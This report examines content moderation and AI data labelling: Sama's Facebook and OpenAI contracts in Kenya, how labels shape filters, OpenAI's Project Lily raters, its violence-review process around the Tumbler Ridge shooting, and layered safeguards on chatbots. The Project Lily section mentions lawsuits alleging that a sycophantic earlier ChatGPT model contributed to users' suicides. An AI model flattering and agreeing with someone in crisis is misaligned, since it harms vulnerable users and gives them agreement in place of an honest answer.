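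Much of what outsiders know about both jobs comes from Billy Perrigo, a journalist at TIME, who worked from payslips and internal documents. He also interviewed more than a dozen current and former employees about the Facebook work, but only four about the OpenAI work.

### Fifty seconds an item

Perrigo (2022), in *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, describes an office of nearly 200 moderators who spoke at least 11 African languages between them. Sama recruited across the continent, and two moderators said they had answered advertisements for call centre agents. Daniel Motaung, a South African graduate, said he learned what the job involved only after moving to Kenya and signing a non-disclosure agreement.

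Moderators from abroad took home about $2.20 an hour and Kenyans about $1.46. Sama said it paid three times the Kenyan minimum wage. Two weeks after the story appeared, Sama raised every moderator's pay by 20,000 shillings ($176) a month, which brought the lowest pay to about $2.20 an hour (Perrigo 2022, *Facebook Content Moderators in Kenya To Receive Pay Rise*).

The targets were looser than those in India. Moderators had to average about 50 seconds an item and agree with a quality analyst 84% of the time. Sama moved the time target between 36 and 70 seconds depending on workload. At 50 seconds an item, a moderator would review 576 items in eight hours and could make 92 wrong decisions without missing the accuracy target.

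But the 50-second average also covered videos that ran for hours. Facebook instructed moderators to clear a video after watching 15 seconds if its title, transcript, thumbnail and top comments looked innocent and nobody had flagged a particular moment. In one two-hour video, a man speaking Amharic called anyone married to a Tigrayan or an Oromo a traitor. The video stayed up for at least three months after an Ethiopian digital rights group reported it. Perrigo plausibly suggests that the instruction may explain such cases, but he doesn't establish that a moderator opened this video and stopped watching too soon. Meta said the instruction let moderators use their judgement and avoid wasting time on long videos with no apparent violation.

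In July 2019 Motaung led more than 100 colleagues in demanding double pay and threatening to strike. Sama fired him in August for alleged bullying and coercion, while he was drafting papers to register a union. The company denies that any strike took place.

### Three contracts with OpenAI

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that OpenAI began sending passages of text to Sama in November 2021. OpenAI had signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen workers formed three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

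OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama said they earned $1.46 to $3.74, and that the $12.50 also had to cover premises, quality analysts and team leaders. Junior labellers earned a basic salary of 21,000 shillings ($170) a month, plus a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material and commission for speed and accuracy. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets.

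Workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said 70. A worker would have had about two to four minutes for each passage at the workers' figures, or nearly eight at Sama's. Some passages ran to well over 1,000 words, so someone labelling 250 a day could hardly have read the long ones properly.

The contracts' value allows a rough check on the figures for passages per shift. OpenAI put their eventual value at about $150,000, enough for 12,000 hours of work, or 1,333 nine-hour shifts. That would cover about 93,000 passages at Sama's figure of 70 a shift, or 200,000 at 150. OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages, which fits Sama's figure better, but the workers' figures could also fit if two or three people labelled each passage.

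The arrangement ended eight months early. In February 2022 Sama started collecting images for OpenAI and delivered 1,400, some of which were categorised in a billing document as child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had asked for illegal categories only after the work began. OpenAI called it a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and hadn't opened them. Sama cancelled all its OpenAI projects, but employees said managers told them the reason was bad publicity from the Facebook story. Both the images and the publicity may have contributed. Most of the labellers moved to work without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs.

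Sama left content moderation altogether in March 2023, giving up a $3.9 million Facebook contract and cutting about 200 jobs.

### How a label becomes part of a filter

The process starts with a guide that defines the categories. In OpenAI's image codes, for example, C4 meant child sexual abuse, C3 included rape and bestiality, and V3 meant graphic death or injury. A labeller reads a passage and chooses a category, and a quality analyst checks the work. Engineers then train a classifier on the labelled passages, adjusting it until its scores come close to the labels. They test it on passages they held back and choose a threshold.

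OpenAI confirmed that Sama's workers had contributed to a detector that it eventually built into ChatGPT. The detector was meant to catch toxic replies before they reached the user. The workers' labels also helped OpenAI remove toxic text from training data.

Some passages don't fit the guide. In March 2022 a labeller was reading an explicit story that began with a rape but later described the victim as responding. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether the story counted as sexual violence, but the document that Perrigo saw contains no answer.

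Suppose that a share *q* of labellers would call stories like this one sexual violence. A standard training method penalises a classifier that gives them the score *s* by an average of:

*L*(*s*) = −*q* ln *s* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *s*)

This penalty is smallest when *s* = *q*. If 60% of labellers say yes, the classifier learns to score such stories at about 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 then blocks them, and a threshold of 0.7 lets them through. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides the question the labellers disagreed on, perhaps without knowing that it came up.

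If three people label each story and the company keeps only the majority's answer, the score rises to about 0.65. If OpenAI had replied that any story with a rape in it counts, and everyone had followed that ruling, the score would approach 1. One sentence in the guide can outweigh hundreds of individual judgements. (OpenAI may have combined its labels in some other way.)

Targets can also hide disagreement. A labeller on commission had a reason to copy her analyst's reading of such stories, like the moderators who tried to predict their auditors' decisions. Copying would make the labels look more consistent without making anyone better at judging consent.

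The labelled passages also contain a higher share of violations than the text the filter will process, because a company needs many violations to train on and collects them deliberately. The classifier in the earlier worked example had a precision of 8.3% on uploaded posts, but it would reach 98.9% on a test set in which half the passages were violations. A company that looked only at its test results would badly underestimate how often the filter blocks harmless replies.

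### Judging before anyone has typed anything

A Facebook moderator decides about a particular post, and its author can often appeal. A ChatGPT labeller's decision has no immediate effect on any user. It becomes one of thousands of examples used to train the filter, which is later applied to conversations the labeller will never see. If the filter wrongly blocks an answer to a rape survivor's question, the labeller won't hear about it, and she couldn't tell whether her labels were responsible. MegaTech's contractors often didn't learn what happened after they escalated a suicide threat, but they knew which video they had acted on.

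This arrangement protects users from one person's carelessness, because other labels usually outweigh a single bad one. It protects them much less from a bad guide or a mistake that most labellers share.

Mistakes are especially hard to notice when a company uses the filter to clean training data, because users don't see the deleted passages and can't complain about them as they might about a blocked reply. If the filter deletes survivors' accounts along with pornography, a model trained on the remaining data may have less information about the subject.

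The two kinds of work overlap. Facebook also trains classifiers on its moderators' decisions, and an AI company can keep labelling real conversations after launching a product.

Labellers may also see a higher share of disturbing material than moderators do, because the company has selected it for them. All four workers who spoke to Perrigo said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They described counselling as rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. Four accounts are too few to show how common such harm was, but they suggest that working with disturbing text can be harmful even without pictures.

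### Moderators and labellers as researchers

In 2024, the sociologist Milagros Miceli and her colleagues launched the Data Workers' Inquiry, which let workers study their own workplaces. It is modelled on a questionnaire that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880. With support from trained researchers, moderators and data workers in several countries chose their own questions, gathered evidence from colleagues and presented it in reports, films or podcasts. Fasica Gebrekidan, who had moderated Facebook posts at Sama, wrote about mental illness and drug dependency among African moderators.

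A former colleague has advantages as an interviewer. She knows what a handling time is, and people may tell her about drug use that they would hide from an employer or a visiting academic. She can also recognise when an official procedure, such as a weekly wellness break, doesn't match what happens in practice.

But the workers interviewed people they knew, so the sample isn't random, and the project openly aims to strengthen workers' bargaining power. Its testimony can show that some moderators became dependent on drugs, but not what share of them did.

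Agreement between accounts from Nairobi is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the city's former Facebook moderators are a fairly small group and some of the same people may have spoken to journalists, researchers and lawyers. Moderators told Coda Story in 2023 about PTSD, depression, insomnia and thoughts of suicide, which fits the accounts in TIME and the Inquiry. Payslips and contracts are valuable because they don't depend on anyone's memory. Stenzel and colleagues planned a book for 2026 that sets first-hand accounts from moderators beside academic case studies, which could help if the two draw on different people.

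### The diagnoses in the Kenyan litigation

Motaung sued Meta and Sama in Nairobi in May 2022, alleging forced labour, human trafficking and union busting, according to TIME's *Meta Accused of Human Trafficking and Union Busting in Kenya*. Sama called the allegations "disappointing and inaccurate". A larger group of former moderators later brought their own case.

In December 2024 that group's lawyers filed medical reports by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital. Of the 185 moderators in the case, 144 had volunteered for a psychological assessment. Kanyanya diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 of them and classed 81% as severe.

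These rates are far higher than the roughly one in four that clinical researchers found with questionnaires. One reason is that people who believe a job has made them ill are more likely to sue, and the worst affected of those who sue may be the most willing to be assessed. The claimants also stood to gain from a diagnosis, and Meta and Sama stand to gain from casting doubt on it. The reports could still be correct, but assessments by a doctor who didn't know which side had requested them would be more persuasive.

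The number of people diagnosed is more informative than the percentage. If 500 people moderated Facebook at Sama over the four years, and none of those Kanyanya didn't assess had PTSD, the rate would still be about 28%. With 1,000 people, it would be 14%. Staff turnover was high, so a reliable total would help a great deal.

The cause is harder to establish. Some moderators came from Ethiopia and reviewed posts about a civil war there. Moderators also lost their jobs when the contract ended, and those from abroad could lose the right to stay in Kenya. A comparison with Sama employees who labelled harmless pictures over the same years would help separate the effects of the content from those of losing the job.

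In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts had no power to hear the cases against it. Muthoni reports on a claim that comes to 120 million shillings a person in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. In mid-November 2026 the parties were still disputing whether Meta was responsible for people it had never formally employed. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) describes a new call by the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, for compensation.

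Meta's responsibility now matters more because Sama is closing. Sama kept handling data for Meta after it left moderation, until Meta ended that contract too. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) covers the layoffs that followed in April. Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm* (2026) reports that staff had six days' notice, and that Meta had earlier paused the work over allegations that workers had to view private footage from its smart glasses. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that Sama said at the time it would continue with data annotation and model evaluation. By November it was liquidating its assets and blaming lawsuits, according to Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026). Moderators who win against Sama may have to compete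 with its other creditors for what is left.

Aapti Institute and GIZ warn that companies that hire through digital platforms can leave a country abruptly. Sama had a physical office and more than a thousand staff in Nairobi, but its workers were hardly better protected than those hired through platforms.

Another case against Meta in Nairobi concerns harm to users. Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred during the Tigray war. One claimant's father, a chemistry professor, was shot dead in 2021 after posts on Facebook targeted him. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that the case was due back in the High Court on 12 November 2026. If the moderators' complaints about their work targets are accurate, the same working conditions may be relevant to both cases.

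### Project Lily and the scoring of real conversations

OpenAI now employs hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, draws on leaked documents, real prompts and an interview with someone who works with them. The contractors summarise what the user wants, then rate and criticise several possible replies. One aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter and agree with users.

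Contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI first runs a program meant to remove personal details, but some get through. A contractor may also see a summary of what the user has asked before, and sometimes where they live. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation private, so they presumably didn't expect a stranger to read it.

| | Facebook moderation at Sama | Text labelling for OpenAI | Project Lily |
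|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Users' posts | Passages of harmful text | Real prompts and possible replies |
| Question | Does this post break a rule? | What kind of harm does this describe? | How good is each reply? |
| Immediate effect | The post stays up or comes down | None | None |
| Later effect | May train a classifier | Trains a filter | Changes how ChatGPT answers |

This scoring is separate from OpenAI's review of dangerous conversations, in which human reviewers consider whether a user may be planning to hurt someone and whether the company should act. Project Lily raters judge the chatbot's replies, which can be clear, warm and accurate even when the user is planning an attack.

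The guide tells raters to escalate any task with a potential safety concern. This is a sensible precaution, but it can't work as a system for finding dangerous users. If 500 raters each read 100 conversations a day for a week, and every conversation came from a different user, they would still reach fewer than one in 2,500 of ChatGPT's 900 million users.

Scoring for quality can nevertheless affect safety. Several lawsuits allege that a sycophantic earlier model contributed to users' suicides. If raters reward flattery because it is pleasant to read, the next model may be more likely to agree with someone in crisis.

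### Raters who let a chatbot do the rating

Some contractors have used AI to do this work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) cites three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. All three described rules against using AI, and two said people had lost their jobs for breaking them. Two of the three had worked for the vendor Mercor, which said it immediately removes anyone it catches using AI.

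The contractors who check others' work look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. They are not allowed to use detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable, or to tell the person why they suspect AI. Keeping the reasons secret makes cheating harder to disguise, but it also leaves people who are wrongly accused less able to defend themselves. Moderators at Phoenix could at least argue with an auditor to get a lost point back.

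Another contractor, who had trained models for various companies, admitted to choosing replies at random or deliberately picking the worst, and wondered whether it made any difference among hundreds of raters. Suppose 60% of honest raters prefer the plainer of two replies. If a fifth of all raters choose at random, the plainer reply still gets 58% of the votes, and if that fifth vote against their own judgement, it gets 56%. But if that fifth all follow a chatbot that prefers the more flattering reply, the plainer one loses with 48%.

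Careless raters' errors mostly cancel out, but raters who consult the same chatbot all repeat its errors. A company could look for chatbot use by including pairs of replies on which people and chatbots are known to disagree. Those checks would also flag some honest raters whose preferences happen to match the chatbot's answers, so the company shouldn't fire anyone over a single wrong answer.

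## OpenAI's review of violent conversations and the Tumbler Ridge account

Some of OpenAI's reviewers, unlike the Project Lily contractors Cox describes, read conversations because the user may be planning violence. They consider whether to close the account and whether to report the user to the police, which OpenAI calls a referral. In June 2025 OpenAI closed the account of a teenager in British Columbia without referring her. Eight months later, according to the authorities, she killed eight people and then herself. Six of the victims were at a school in the town of Tumbler Ridge.

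The evidence about these reviewers comes from lawsuits, journalism and OpenAI's statements, not from fieldwork. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. It opens with a woman called Sarah, who used to feel as though she read people's diaries for a living. OpenAI's descriptions leave out how long a reviewer spends on a conversation and how often two reviewers disagree. Interviews with platform moderators have been good at bringing out this kind of detail.

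### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI's fullest account of the process is *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). OpenAI published it on 28 April, the week that the first victims' families sued (NPR, 2026). It describes how the process is supposed to work, which may differ from what a small team does when it is busy.

Software searches first. Classifiers score conversations, and so do reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in steps before answering. Other programs look for blocked terms and copies of known material. People can also report content, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*.

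A trained reviewer then reads the flagged conversation, along with the messages around it and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. That is much more context than the Indian moderators had, whose tools often separated a post from its thread. The reviewer can reach one of three outcomes:

- The user has broken a rule, or may carry out an act of violence.
- The case needs escalation to a more detailed human review.
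- The case is harmless or low-risk, and the reviewer dismisses it or gives it a lower priority.

If the offence is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI closes all the user's accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal. In 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described a "small team" that reviews users planning to harm others and has the authority to ban accounts.

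Staff investigate cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply, assessing the risk against structured criteria that OpenAI doesn't list. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If staff find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

Deciding whether to refer a user is far harder than deciding whether to ban one, because the reviewer has to predict what the user will do next rather than judge what the user has already done. She seldom finds out whether her prediction was right. An auditor can check a ban against the rules the next day, but for a referral he can only say whether he would have made the same guess.

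### One account, from June 2025 to February 2026

OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. Reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police, according to a letter that O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police because, O'Leary wrote, "we did not identify credible and imminent planning".

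O'Leary's "we" seems to include people who disagreed. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson PC, the law firm that represents the victims, relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity, and that some wanted to contact the Canadian police but the company's leaders decided against it. The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter* says that the conversations described several scenarios involving gun violence, and that some staff took them as a sign that she meant to commit it. O'Leary's sentence therefore gives the company's conclusion, which the employees who knew the conversations best may not have shared.

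Van Rootselaar opened a second account, although OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a member of staff at the school. OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public, and then passed it to the police. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town for not having alerted the police before the killings.

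O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, and that it would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. OpenAI had brought in outside experts to help refine the criteria "several months" before her letter, so it may well have changed them before the shooting. If it did, rereading the accounts it had already banned for violence might have turned this one up. Her letter doesn't mention any such review. It would have taken fairly little work, since the software had already found these accounts and people had already read them. A review like this seems sensible whenever a company lowers its threshold for referral.

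### Detection, threshold and authority

The process could have failed in three places, and the evidence about each is of a different quality.

| | What OpenAI has said | What the lawsuits allege | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | It flagged the first account and missed the second until after the shooting | The company did nothing when the conversations continued | Whether any system flagged the second account before the shooting |
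| Referral threshold | The first account fell short in 2025 but would qualify now | Investigators found a credible threat against real people | How many other users the new criteria would catch |
| Authority | The head of global affairs had no part in the decision | The global affairs team overruled the investigators | Who made the final decision |

OpenAI detected the attacker's first account in June 2025, eight months before the attack. A better classifier would have made no difference then, because a person was already reading the conversations. OpenAI admits that it failed to detect her second account. As a side effect of the ban, OpenAI could no longer see what she wrote on the first account. A company that bans a possibly dangerous user without telling anyone leaves that user unmonitored.

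The threshold for a referral in 2025 was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". An attack eight months away isn't "imminent" in the ordinary sense of the word. The people who decided against a referral may therefore have applied the rule correctly, and if so, the fault was in the rule. The Phoenix moderator Miguel similarly followed a rule correctly when he left up a post about sterilising autistic people.

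OpenAI no longer expects a user to spell out the target, means and timing of an attack. But it has kept the words "imminent and credible", so its staff now have to infer imminence from less detail. OpenAI says it would refer the account today, which is believable but easy to say now that the user has killed eight people. A fairer test would be to mix the June 2025 conversations with others flagged that month and give them all to reviewers who didn't know the case. This would show whether they would refer this account, and how many harmless users they would refer too.

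The parties disagree most about who had authority over the decision. According to Edelson PC (2026), the complaints filed in April 2026 allege that a specialised safety team judged her a credible and specific threat and urged the company's leaders to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but the leaders overruled it. In September, students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes their new allegation that the global affairs team overruled the recommendation. Chris Lehane leads that team, which handles public relations and public policy. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it, meaning that the plaintiff believes this but can't vouch for it first-hand.

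Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, not to Lehane, and that public relations played no part. Claims Journal (2026) quotes the same denial.

If Kwon is right, the September allegation about Lehane is false, but the April one could still be true. In the statements these two outlets quote, he doesn't say who made the decision or whether the investigators had recommended a referral. Someone in his own part of the company could have rejected such a recommendation for reasons unrelated to publicity.

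The remedy depends on which account is right. New criteria may be enough if the old ones were too strict, but if a senior executive can overrule the investigators, he can still do so under the new criteria. FanBase moderators needed another moderator's agreement to delete a large room, whereas at OpenAI, if the complaints are right, people further from the evidence than the investigators made the final decision.

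There is still a good case for requiring a second approval, because people who read violent conversations all day may start to see threats where there are none, and a referral can get a harmless person jailed. But the second approver's job shouldn't include protecting the company's image, and they should have to write down their reasons for refusing a referral.

British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. It is asking the court to make OpenAI pay for the province's recovery from the attack and change how it handles such conversations, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province relies partly on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, along with whistleblowers, so its complaint is not fully independent confirmation of the newspaper's findings. OpenAI's internal messages from June 2025 would probably confirm or refute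 those findings, but if the parties settle, the public may never see them. Facebook's settlement with its moderators likewise left the main question undecided.

### How sure should a reviewer be?

People who plan attacks are so rare that even an excellent process will also report many people who are not planning one. Suppose that in one quarter, 100 of ChatGPT's 900 million users discuss an attack they intend to carry out. A classifier flags 90 of them, along with one in every 100,000 harmless users, a false positive rate a thousand times lower than in the earlier worked example. The review queue holds 9,090 people, of whom 1% are dangerous. If reviewers judge 95% of each group correctly and refer everyone they think is dangerous, they refer about 86 dangerous people and 450 harmless ones.

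Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a user will attack, *s* the chance that the police prevent the attack once they know, *h* the harm an attack does and *c* the harm of a mistaken referral. A referral does more good than harm on average when:

*p* × *s* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken referral, and the police prevent one in five of the attacks they hear about, reporting someone breaks even when *p* is about 0.5%. The average person in the queue has a higher *p* than that, so OpenAI should apparently report all 9,090 of them without human review.

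That conclusion is wrong, partly because *s* depends on how many reports the police receive. If 9,090 reports overwhelmed the police and they prevented only one attack in 50, the break-even value would rise to 4.8%, well above the average for the queue. The people reviewers picked out would still be above it, at 16%. So reviewers are useful even if five in six of their referrals are mistaken, because they keep the list short enough for the police to act on.

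Nobody can accurately estimate *p* from a conversation. The formula is mainly useful for clarifying disagreements over a phrase like "imminent and credible". One reviewer may take the phrase to mean a 5% chance and another a 50% chance, and both would be applying OpenAI's policy as written.

The number of reviewers also limits how sensitive the software can be. At 20 minutes a case, about six people could read the 9,090 cases in a quarter. If OpenAI lowered the classifier's threshold so that it flagged one harmless user in 10,000, the company would need nearly 60 reviewers. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess its automated systems' thresholds. For a team that already can't keep up, a lower threshold without more staff would only make the queue longer, and an urgent case could wait for days.

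### When the user may be harmless

*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes an arrest in Brazil that OpenAI cites as a success, though the suspect denies guilt. The 36-year-old farmer is accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

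He may be guilty, and almost anybody would want OpenAI to pass on a report that a man is planning to kill his child. But his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's queries and not ChatGPT's replies. If so, that is a serious gap, because a violent message can look very different if the chatbot had just proposed a scene for a story or had encouraged him. OpenAI defends its human review by saying that reviewers see the surrounding conversation, and the police need to see it for the same reason.

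A mistaken referral is also harder to undo than a mistaken ban. A banned user knows about the ban and can appeal it. OpenAI's descriptions of its appeals process cover enforcement decisions but don't mention referrals, and a user may not learn of a referral until the police arrive, when an appeal to OpenAI would be of little use.

Users lose privacy when reviewers read their conversations, even if no one calls the police. In the example above, reviewers would read the private conversations of 9,000 harmless people every quarter. OpenAI says that reviewers have limited access, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. These safeguards reduce the harm of having a stranger read a private conversation, but don't remove it. People who are frightened by their own violent thoughts may also decide not to mention them to ChatGPT. Some of them would have accepted help, and a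 lower threshold for referral might deter them from doing so.

The lawsuits push OpenAI towards reporting more people. If the company fails to report a user who goes on to kill someone, the victim's family can sue and has strong reason to. A harmless person whom it reports may never learn why the police came, and would probably find it hard to prove that the visit caused harm. OpenAI therefore faces more legal risk from a false negative than from a false positive, whatever the right balance between them is. A law that punished only failures to report would have the same effect.

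Milder measures can reasonably have a lower threshold, just as Meta demotes some posts it isn't sure enough to remove. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert when OpenAI deactivates their teenager's account over violence. An alert to a parent harms a teenager who poses no threat much less than a police visit would, and the parent may know things that no reviewer can see. The alerts don't cover adults, or teenagers whose parents haven't linked an account.

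### More than 200 referrals

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 and that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. That is about one referral for every 4.5 million users, but this rate alone is not enough to tell whether OpenAI refers too many people or too few. Rijo and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) both list figures that OpenAI left out. The table includes the most important of these and adds two that would reveal missed cases and delays.

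| Missing figure | What it would help to judge |
|---|---|
| Referrals in earlier quarters | Whether the revised criteria changed the number |
| Conversations flagged and reviewed | How selective the reviewers are |
| Arrests, charges and cases the police dropped | How many referrals were justified |
| Countries and agencies that received referrals | Whether the process works outside a few countries |
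| Users reviewed but not referred who later hurt someone | How many dangerous people the process misses |
| Days from flag to referral | Whether warnings arrive in time |

Even complete figures on outcomes would be hard to interpret. If the police visit someone and no attack follows, they may have prevented one, or the person may never have planned one. The moderators at MegaTech had a similar problem with suicide threats, since they heard back only about the cases that ended well.

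The two cases that OpenAI links to don't supply the missing information. One concerns cyberstalking in Florida. The other is the Brazilian farmer's. If he had spent 54 days in custody by 13 August, the police must have arrested him around 20 June. OpenAI would then have reported him before the third quarter began, so he can't be one of the 200.

OpenAI publishes better figures on some of its other dealings with the authorities. For the second half of 2025, it counted ten emergency requests from governments for users' data, and disclosed data in response to one. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 such requests for the first half of 2026. These figures cover governments' requests to OpenAI, not OpenAI's warnings to them, but they show that OpenAI can publish counts and outcomes without identifying anyone.

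In the first half of 2026 OpenAI also sent 126,597 reports of child sexual exploitation to the American clearing house that MegaTech's moderators used, roughly 300 times the rate of its referrals over violence. Software can match a known abuse image against a stored copy, whereas somebody has to judge whether a violent message is serious, so the gap doesn't mean that OpenAI neglects violence. American law also requires companies to report child abuse material they become aware of, but not to search for it. Earlier, OpenAI's investigators were looking for such material, fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

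OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo points out that OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing any particular figure, such as referrals by country or the number of bans.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now helps run a nonprofit that studies AI risks, told Bond that only people who profit from the technology examine the companies' safety systems. He wants an independent authority to enforce rules on the companies. Such an authority could start by reading a random sample of closed cases, under the same confidentiality rules as OpenAI's reviewers. The sample should include users whom reviewers dismissed or banned without a referral, because a count of referrals would miss them, as it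 would have missed Van Rootselaar in June 2025.

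## Which findings carry over to generative models

OpenAI's reviewers do much the same work as platform moderators, but a chatbot's developer can also train the model itself to refuse, a safeguard that no platform has. OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers that run alongside the model and later detection of misuse. Together they form a layered safeguard, a sequence of checks that are each meant to catch what the others miss.

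| Safeguard on a generative model | Nearest equivalent on a platform | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | None, since a platform can't train its users | Changes the content before any check sees it |
| Classifiers on prompts and answers | Classifiers on uploaded posts | May have to act before the answer appears |
| Account-level monitoring | Strikes and bans | Can also make the model more cautious with one user |
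| Human review | Moderators' queues | Usually comes after the user has read the answer |

In one account-level example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. This is milder than a ban but may be harder to contest, because a user who doesn't know about the flag will notice only that the model has become less helpful.

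### Private, fast and partly written by the company

Unlike MegaTech, an AI company can't rely on its users to find most harmful content. A private conversation has no bystanders, a user who is planning something harmful won't report himself, and the person at risk usually doesn't see the conversation. Without user reports, the company also has less evidence about what its classifiers miss. It could have people read a random sample of conversations, but if one in 100,000 contained a serious threat, they would have to read about a million private conversations to find ten.

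The company's own system also writes half of the conversation. A harmless prompt can lead to a prohibited answer, and it would be unfair to count that against the user. The company has a better remedy than a platform does, because it can retrain the model. It may also face greater legal liability. Carozza and Nossel (2025), two members of Meta's Oversight Board, write in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* that American law generally shields platforms from liability for users' posts, but that legal experts largely expect chatbots to have no such protection.

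A doubtful post can wait in a queue for a moderator, but someone who asks a chatbot a question expects an answer within seconds. Even a moderator who took 19 seconds would be too slow. Software therefore has to decide without human review whether to show the answer, as YouTube's software did in spring 2020, though for chatbots the arrangement is permanent. There are still options between showing and blocking. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up Claude Fable 5 to send some requests about biology and cybersecurity to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Meta's demotion of doubtful posts is similar, since both give the software a milder option than blocking when its classification is uncertain.

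Context runs over many messages as well. A conversation can become worrying over several weeks without any single message that breaks a rule, and OpenAI says it has improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations. Longer conversations also create more chances for a false alarm. If a classifier judges each message separately and wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, a conversation of 200 harmless messages has an 18% chance of at least one flag. (That assumes independent errors. In practice a crime novelist would probably get many flags and most other people none.)

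### Testing the advice from platforms

In *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, Appel (2024) argues that lawmakers can save time and avoid known mistakes by using the evidence from social media platforms. AI companies already face some of the same complaints, such as allegations of political bias. In the 2025 version, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Appel recommends countering bias and the perception of it, dealing with specific concerns such as young people's wellbeing and elections, supporting social science research, and taking a more global view.

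Vykhrest (2025) makes a similar case with more urgency in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, drawing on work in TikTok's safety teams and at the Council of Europe. She points out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so AI companies have much less time to learn from mistakes than platforms had. She wants companies to put social scientists and other specialists on their safety teams, build safety in from the start, publish their failures, prepare for unforeseen harms, and involve the people a product might hurt.

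Building safety in from the start is better advice for AI companies than it was for platforms, because an AI company influences every answer through training, while even a carefully designed platform has no control over what people post. The advice is also better suited to AI companies when the aim is to protect young people's wellbeing, since the danger in a chat may be the chatbot's own reply, whereas on a platform it may be a stranger or a classmate.

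Involving people who might be harmed also matters more when no bystander can report a problem. Someone who has lived with an eating disorder may recognise a dangerous answer that a technical tester would consider helpful. The company has to ask such people before release, because they won't see other users' conversations afterwards.

Appel's call for researcher access is easier to meet for chatbots in some ways and harder in others. Researchers can collect public posts and check what a platform left up, but they can collect private chats only if users donate them. They can, however, send a chatbot thousands of test questions and count its refusals, whereas testing a platform this way would mean posting material that breaks its rules. Outsiders can therefore study trained refusals and filters fairly well, but they can't use test questions to study account monitoring or human review, which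 were the parts that mattered in the Tumbler Ridge case.

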